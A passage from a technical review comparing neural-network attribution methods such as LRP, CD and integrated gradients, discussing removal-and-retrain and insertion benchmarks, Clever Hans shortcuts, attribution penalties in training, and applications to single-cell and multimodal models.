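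Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ImageNet network had an accuracy of 76.68%, which fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

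Hooker and colleagues built a test on this, called ROAR (remove and retrain). It deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the result and measures their accuracy. If the attribution method is good, this should lower accuracy more than deleting random pixels does. They first tried the test on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless inputs first. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone.

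On three collections of photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order after retraining, and no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. Two methods that combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image did far better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the scores. The test did not include LRP or CD.

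### What retraining measures

But retraining measures the accuracy of a different network from the one being explained. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also points out that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, for example by recognizing a bird from the shape of the hole.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that an attribution can get a better ROAR score while containing less information about the network it explains. In their counterexample, an image has two pixels and the correct label always equals the first. One attribution correctly reports which pixel a given model relies on, which is sometimes the second. Another is a fixed ranking that always puts the first pixel on top. Deleting the first pixel removes everything a new network could learn from, so the fixed ranking gets the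 best possible score, although it is the same for every model.

They found a similar effect in real images. Deleting a random rectangle that covered half of each bird photograph lowered the accuracy after retraining to 28%, while deleting the same number of scattered pixels lowered it only to 71%. Maps therefore score better in the test if they lead to the deletion of connected areas. Blurring an attribution map, which cannot add information about the network, improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant. This bias toward connected areas may partly explain why the two successful methods did well in ROAR, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

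Without retraining, the bias may be in the opposite direction. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) identifies isolated pixels as a separate cause of falling outputs, so a map that leads to scattered deletions could score well without finding the important evidence.

### Deleting and inserting

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that the choice of how to delete inputs can change the ranking of attribution methods. The direction of the test matters too. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so the output should rise quickly if the attribution method is good.

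Zhang and McMillan (2025) ran deletion and insertion tests on the same ImageNet photographs in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. With VGG-16, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of all the methods, an average class probability of 0.039, where lower is better. It also had the worst insertion score, 0.098, where higher is better. GradCAM scored 0.102 on deletion and 0.453 on insertion. Evidently, removing pixels can disrupt a prediction even when those pixels can't support it by themselves.

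The difficulty remains even when the deleted pixels are filled in more carefully. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* reports a removal test that painted over deleted pixels to match their surroundings. Deleting the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the output by far the fastest at first, but then the decline stalled. The review links the early drop to adversarial examples and notes that LRP and occlusion did not produce them.

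### The same output by another route

Zhang and McMillan also asked whether a high insertion score means that the network is recognizing the image in its usual way. They built a method that adjusts a map to maximize the insertion score. On ImageNet, the method scored 0.729 with VGG-16 and 0.849 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.487 and 0.566 for the best existing methods, but its maps were fragmented and noisy.

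To see how the network was reaching its answer, Zhang and McMillan looked at the channels in its last feature block, each of which detects one kind of pattern. For each photograph, they switched off the channels the original prediction depended on most until the class probability had halved, then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The existing methods kept between 36% and 46% of their insertion scores, but the optimized maps kept 79% on VGG-16 and 82% on ResNet-50. Switching off equally many random channels made almost no difference. The optimized maps were producing the right output largely without the features behind the original prediction, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. The same optimization also made the convolutional networks output a requested class from a completely black image in at least 92.8% of attempts.

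The experiment shows that an output-based score can be high for the wrong reason, but the researchers designed these maps to exploit the test. It is less clear whether ordinary attributions also score high for the wrong reason. The only LRP variant they tested was AttnLRP, on the image transformer DeiT-Small, where they masked image patches instead of channels. AttnLRP kept 47% of its insertion score and the optimized maps kept 45%, but AttnLRP left the network's activations closer to their original values. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that the patch test does not separate AttnLRP from the optimized maps, so it is little evidence against AttnLRP.

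### LRP against CD

Tests with known answers avoid some of these problems. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared LRP with CD on LSTMs trained to do arithmetic. Each network read a sequence of numbers and had to either add two of them or subtract the second of the two from the first, ignoring the rest. They trained 50 networks per task, each with one hidden unit, and all were almost free of error.

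For subtraction, it seems obvious that the first number's score should rise with its value, the second's should fall with its value, and the distractions should score zero. The LRP variants differ in how they treat a gate multiplied by a signal.

| Method, subtraction task | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −1 | 100% |
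| LRP, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25% |
| CD | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42% |
| LRP, proportional split | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15% |

The first four methods in the table were nearly perfect on addition, while the equal and proportional splits failed there too. Subtraction is harder because the network must store which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that CD fails because the gates are close to their limits of 0 and 1, where its way of dividing a curved function becomes inaccurate. They suspect that leave-one-out fails because the networks were never trained on a sequence with only one number.

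This is a serious result against CD, although it is unclear from the task what the second number should contribute by itself, which is what CD is meant to measure. The network subtracts that number only because another number came before it, so its effect depends on an interaction. But CD's scores for the first number were also poor, and they varied widely between networks that computed the same function.

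A follow-up on the same tasks, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), reports that the best LRP variant gets worse when the LSTM has more memory cells. The people who ran the comparison had helped develop LRP and had proposed that variant.

Their second experiment was a removal test on film reviews. They deleted up to three words per sentence and rescaled the change in accuracy so that random deletion counts as 0 and leave-one-out based on class probabilities counts as 100. When they deleted the most relevant words first from correctly classified sentences, LRP scored 97, CD 92, gradient × input 66 and the gradient 35. With standard deviations of up to 16, the difference between LRP and CD means little. In misclassified sentences, the researchers deleted the words that scored lowest for the correct class, which should raise accuracy. LRP scored 49, CD 36 and gradient × input 31, with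 standard deviations below 5, so LRP was somewhat better than CD at finding words that had pushed the network toward the wrong class.

### Does the right answer show what the model used?

In the arithmetic tasks, the network's outputs are almost exactly right, so the researchers know what function it computes. Most benchmarks provide only an annotation of the inputs that ought to matter.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) compares ten attribution methods using computer-generated pictures of simple objects and questions about them. It avoids removal tests because they feed the network unnatural images. An attribution does well if its relevance falls on the objects that the question concerns. In generated scenes, designers can give each object its properties independently, so a network that reliably names an object's colour must be using that object,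 which isn't guaranteed with photographs or ordinary text.

The 2025 benchmark in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses about 29,000 real sentences. A language model chooses between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and the attribution, which explains the difference between the two logits, should identify the verb's subject. The paper compares LRP and AttnLRP with gradient methods and with ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit splits a logit into each layer's contribution, then traces the attention layers' contributions back to the tokens but leaves the feed-forward layers' contributions where they arose.

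The table shows the average of 1 divided by the rank of the highest-scoring token in the subject. A score of 1 means a token in the subject always ranked first. "LRP" in the table means CP-LRP.

| Model | LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Gradient × input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.637 | 0.705 | – | 0.718 | 0.316 | 0.149 |
| BERT large | 0.521 | 0.580 | – | 0.551 | 0.249 | 0.149 |
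| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.808 | 0.551 | 0.353 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.546 | 0.408 | 0.360 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.623 | 0.366 | 0.407 | 0.326 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.557 | 0.311 | 0.413 | 0.326 |

AttnLRP is clearly best on the Llama models but comes third on GPT-2, behind ALTI-Logit and LRP. The researchers can't yet explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar parts. Two other measures gave broadly the same order. LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit did worse than random scores on a fourth measure, which requires every token outside the subject to have a score of zero or less. The researchers reasonably blame the measure, since other words in a sentence can also help the model.

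The labels can be wrong. An earlier version of this benchmark marked the first subject in the sentence, even if it belonged to another verb. With those labels, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small, compared with 0.81 after the correction. The new labels come from an automatic parser, which also makes mistakes.

Even correct labels would not show which words the model used. Jumelet and colleagues found that an LSTM's gate biases alone usually favoured the singular verb. If a transformer has a similar default, a faithful attribution for a singular verb might give the subject little relevance, and the benchmark would count that as an error. The researchers included only sentences where the model chose the right verb form, but a model can choose correctly by default. The benchmark is therefore partly a test of plausibility. A low score is a reason to examine a method more closely, but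 a difference between two high scores is weak evidence of which method is more faithful.

### Fourteen methods on ten vision networks

In a broader comparison in 2026, Nishankar and colleagues tested their own method, HiLRP, against 14 others on ten image networks. They counted how often the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in the photograph, using 100 images for each combination of method and network. They conclude that none of the 14 earlier methods is reliable on every type of network. GradCAM's highest-scoring pixel, for example, lay on the object in every image with three of the transformers, but in only 55% of images with EfficientViT-B2, whose attention works differently. Some methods based on attention weights could not run on most of the networks.

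Whether LIME or HiLRP is more reliable depends on whether one compares their lowest scores or their averages. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image, scored at least 80% on all ten networks. HiLRP averaged 91% on the eight transformers, higher than any other method that ran on all of them, but scored only 70% on the standard transformer ViT-B. HiLRP's scores on those eight ranged from 70% to 98% and LIME's from 80% to 90%, although the paper says that HiLRP has the smallest spread across architectures.

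The object test is also easy to pass. Most of the photographs show one large object near the centre, so a fixed map with a bright spot in the middle does very well without using the image. Attributions can pass even when their sum is far from the logit. When the researchers applied AttnLRP without special rules for layers that shrink the image representation, the pixel relevances added up to zero on four of five networks and to about three times the logit on the fifth. Yet the highest-scoring pixel was still on the object in 80% to 98% of the images. HiLRP's scores added up to between 13% and 77% of the logit, which is better but still far from conservation.

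Nishankar and colleagues also tested Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure that compares the scores of masked regions with the resulting change in the output. Across 118 combinations of method and network, average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, while scores for single images typically varied by 0.23. The researchers call the measure indistinguishable from noise and explain that these networks hardly react when part of an image is missing. This somewhat overstates the case, because an average over 100 images varies about ten times less than a single score, so an average of 0.085 could be a real effect. But correlations this small are of little use for choosing a method, since methods that locate the object well scored no better than those that locate it badly.

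An alternative test compared attributions with estimated Shapley values for segments of 50 images. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with these values was 0.417 for HiLRP and 0.077 for GradCAM. On the other two networks, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

### Which rankings hold up?

The most consistent result is that LRP with suitable rules does better than the plain gradient. This holds in tests that delete image regions or words, and for most of the language models in the verb test, with BERT base as a partial exception. LRP also beats gradient × input fairly consistently in networks with gates, attention or normalization, where the two methods differ most.

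There is much less evidence on LRP and CD. On LSTMs, the two are about equally good at finding words that support a prediction, but LRP is better at finding words that count against it and does better on subtraction tasks. The large comparisons on transformers don't include CD, so they don't show whether LRP is also better there.

The ranking of LRP's rules changes from one kind of network to another. Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product failed even at addition in the LSTMs, but AttnLRP, which uses an equal split, did best on Llama. Giving all the relevance to one factor worked best in the LSTMs and beat AttnLRP on GPT-2. The ε rule slightly outperformed the αβ rule on early image networks, but the γ rule was far better than the ε rule on image transformers. So a rule's good result on one kind of network is weak evidence that it will work well on another.

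## Have the attributions exposed real flaws in models?

If a heatmap suggests that a model relies on something it shouldn't, researchers can also test the attribution by changing that part of the input, or retraining the model, and checking whether the predictions change as the heatmap implies.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. It compares two image classifiers on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarizes the statistics of small image patches. LRP can be applied to both. The two had almost the same average precision on horses, 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

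In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while much of the older classifier's relevance lay on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag because they came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the dataset as a benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

When Lapuschkin et al. erased the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognized the horse, but the network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier detected a horse. They call models like the older classifier Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

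The two edits are convincing because either could have contradicted the heatmap. But they don't test whether the scores are the right size or show that LRP was needed to find the tag. Occlusion would presumably have found it too, since covering the tag changes the prediction.

The same classifier recognized boats mainly by the water. Given a shipwreck on land, it found strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane" instead.

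### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole dataset

Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps carefully, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which groups similar ones:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every picture of a class and shrink it to 20 × 20 values.
2. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most.
3. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each completely separate group gives one eigenvalue of zero. Real groups overlap a little, so one looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.
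4. Look at examples from each group.

The older classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures fell into four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other show-jumping equipment; tags in upright pictures; and tags in wide pictures. Grouping the photographs themselves sorted them by colour and composition, so it did not reveal the tags. The method compares heatmaps position by position, so a tag whose position varied between pictures would probably be harder to find.

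The researchers already knew about the tag, so a second discovery is better evidence for the method. The neural network needed square inputs, and the software had padded the photographs by repeating their edge pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue borders, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the output, which confirmed that the network relied on the borders.

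They also studied a network that played the video game Pinball, where the heatmaps gave almost no relevance to the flippers. In the recorded games, the network scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over the same switch. This fits the heatmaps, but erasing the flippers from the screen would have been a more direct test of whether the network relied on them.

### Penalizing a score during training

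Once an attribution has exposed a shortcut, one can try to train the model not to use it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, do this by adding a penalty on CD scores to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = Σ_i Σ_c −y_ic · log f(x_i)_c + λ · Σ_i Σ_S |β(x_i,S) − e_i,S|.

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where y_ic is 1 if example i belongs to class c and 0 otherwise. In the second term, β(x_i,S) is the CD score of a group of inputs S, rescaled by a softmax, and e_i,S is the score the user wants. A target of zero trains the network to ignore the group, and λ sets the weight of the second term.

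The choice of attribution affects what the penalty can correct. If the example network should ignore x2, and we leave out the softmax, CD's ReLU rule gives x2 a score of 1, so the penalty is λ. The gradient and the leave-one-out score of x2 are both zero at this input, so a penalty on either would be zero. Penalizing CD scores also takes less computation than penalizing gradients, because training needs only first derivatives.

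Rieger and colleagues applied the method to 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them and none of the malignant ones did, so a network could use the patch as a sign that a lesion was benign. The researchers located the patches automatically by colour and set the target scores for the patches to zero. The table shows the results on test images without patches. AUC measures how well the network ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, and F1 combines the share of malignant lesions it identifies with the share of lesions it labels malignant that really are.

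| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Penalty on gradients | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Penalty on CD scores | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The CD penalty raised F1 by 0.05, but dropping the images with patches alone raised it by 0.03. The remaining 0.02 is small for an average of three runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.012. The later overview by Singh and colleagues reports a larger gain, from 0.67 to 0.73, but omits the comparison with dropping the images. Memory limits also put the gradient penalty at a disadvantage, forcing the researchers to use small batches and try fewer settings.

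These figures measure how well the network diagnoses lesions, not how much it still relies on patches. Pasting patches onto malignant lesions would have tested that reliance directly, as was done with the copyright tag. The researchers instead checked GradCAM heatmaps, which showed less importance on the patches after training. GradCAM is at least a different method from the one whose attributions they had penalized.

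Their test with coloured digits is more direct. Each digit had its own colour in training, and the test set inverted the colours. An ordinary network got 0.2% right. Penalizing the CD scores of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape, raised this to 31.0%, while two gradient-based penalties did no better than the 10% expected from guessing. Since the CD penalty improved accuracy, the CD scores must have reflected some of the network's reliance on colour. But 31% is poor for handwritten digits, so much of that reliance probably remained. In an easier test, where a grey patch in the corner indicated the digit, all three penalties reached at least 97%.

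### A diagnostic for models of single cells

The 2026 paper *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* uses LRP to look for flaws that nobody has identified in advance. It examines Cell2Sentence, a family of language models that read a cell as a list of gene names, most active first, and scGPT, a transformer that reads each gene together with its activity. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's output to identify the cell's type.

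They chose LRP after a removal test, even though such tests have known defects. The table shows the gap between the two removal curves for three of the models, and a larger gap is better.

| Method | Cell2Sentence, 410M | Cell2Sentence, 2B | scGPT, blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention weights constant | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
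| Gradient × input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

LRP ranked known marker genes for many cell types higher than a ranking by gene activity did. Among 22 subtypes of blood cell, the markers also ranked higher when the model's prediction was right than when it was wrong. This suggests that the models use real biology, although agreement with known markers tests the attributions' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

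The paper also found that relevance in Cell2Sentence was concentrated at the start of the gene list. The model may be using a gene's position as a shortcut, but the first genes are also the most active and may be the most informative. The researchers do not settle which explanation is right. Reordering the genes would help to separate the two, although it would also give the model unfamiliar inputs.

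In the second half of the study, the researchers simulated cells with 128 genes and a known network of which gene regulates which, then trained a model to predict what happens when one gene is disturbed. As an intervention, they removed the input that identifies the disturbed gene, which reduced the correlation between predicted and actual responses from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance of that input agreed well with the resulting changes in output (a rank correlation of 0.814). Predictions also tended to be better when this input received a larger share of the relevance (a correlation of 0.897, or 0.666 after allowing for simple properties of the output). A low share could therefore warn of a poor prediction when the right answer is unknown.

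LRP was much less useful for discovering the regulatory network. In one test, the researchers assumed that a biologist would know only which of the six most affected genes were direct targets of the disturbed gene. The LRP scores matched this partial knowledge better than chance, but no better than they matched rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of links. The scores picked out genes that respond strongly rather than those under direct control. LRP may not be the cause, because a faithful attribution can only reflect what the model has learned, and this model may not have learned the network. Its average error over all genes was larger than that of always predicting the average disturbed cell.

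### Changing relevance while a model answers

Models that describe images sometimes mention objects that aren't there. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, from May 2026, starts from the suspicion that such a model is relying too much on text and too little on the image. Its method (called LIME, but unrelated to the older attribution method of that name) uses AttnLRP to measure the relevance of each input token. Before the model produces its next token, the method adjusts the keys and values in its attention layers over seven small steps to minimize

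−(1/|P|) · Σ_i log(exp(R_i/τ) / Σ_k exp(R_k/τ)) + λ · KL.

Here i runs over the set P of image tokens, k runs over all input tokens, and τ is a constant. The first term falls as relevance moves from the text to the image. The KL term keeps the changes small by penalizing predictions that move away from the model's original ones. The method then discards the adjustments and starts again for the next token.

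LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, improved from 79.8% to 87.9% average accuracy on questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. In longer descriptions, the share of sentences that mentioned a non-existent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. The newer MiniCPM-o 4.5 made fewer errors to begin with, and on one set of questions it improved from 92.2% to 93.9%.

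The most informative experiment changes only which tokens gain or lose relevance. It uses questions about objects present in the picture.

| Change in relevance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24 |
| Raise random tokens | 83.35 |
| Raise all image tokens | 90.44 |
| Raise only the object's region | 92.12 |
| Lower all image tokens | 82.65 |
| Lower only the object's region | 79.82 |

Disturbing the model at random has almost no effect, and lowering the object's relevance does the most harm. One would expect this if AttnLRP's scores reflect how much the model uses each part of the image. However, the correct answer to every such question is "yes", so anything that makes the model say "yes" more often would also raise accuracy. (The paper's F1 scores are too low for a test with only "yes" answers, so the set may have included other questions.) A bias towards "yes" can't easily explain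 the gain on the full benchmark, which also asks about absent objects, but the researchers did not report the control experiments for that benchmark.

They also never replaced AttnLRP with another attribution method. A penalty based on gradient × input might work as well, so the results support using some measure of the image's influence more than they support LRP in particular. The method also makes LLaVA produce text 9.4 times more slowly when it uses seven steps. MemVR, a competing method, adds almost no delay and scored 88.5% on one set of questions, compared with 90.3% for this method.

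### When a faithful score misleads about the data

Even if a score is faithful to the model, a user can draw the wrong conclusion from it about the world. Stefan Haufe, Rick Wilming and colleagues have warned that this can happen with suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no relation to the label but help a model cancel noise in another input.

Suppose a model has two inputs:

x1 = signal + noise
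x2 = noise

The label depends only on the signal, and the noise is independent of it. The best model is f = x1 − x2, which recovers the signal exactly. The table shows the scores for the same signal with two different amounts of noise.

| Signal | Noise | x1 | x2 | f | Scores of x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | (5, −2) |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 3 | (1, 2) |

Gradient × input, leave-one-out, the basic LRP rule and CD all give these scores, because the model is linear and has no bias. The scores are faithful, since setting x2 to zero changes the output by exactly x2's score. But in the second row, x2 receives two thirds of the credit although x2 alone contains no information about the signal. If x1 were a blood test that drifts with laboratory temperature and x2 were that temperature, a doctor might conclude that temperature is related to the disease.

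LRP's positive-only rule ignores negative contributions, and only for that reason gives (3, 0) in the first row, which looks like the answer the doctor wants. In the second row it gives (1, 2), like the others.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues recommend looking at how each input varies with the output. The covariance of x1 with f, divided by the variance of f, is 1, and for x2 it is 0. These values correctly identify x1 as the input that carries the signal, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know which inputs the model uses, because without x2 the model's output would be noisy.

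Changing x2 alone changes the output, just as adding the copyright tag did. This shows that the model uses x2, but not that it is wrong to do so. Judging that requires looking at the data. The copyright tag was a shortcut because it appeared mainly on pictures of horses. Suppose instead that every photograph of a skin lesion, benign or malignant, included a colour card, and the network used the card to correct for the lighting. A heatmap might highlight the card just as it highlighted the patches, but training the network to ignore the card would make the diagnoses worse.
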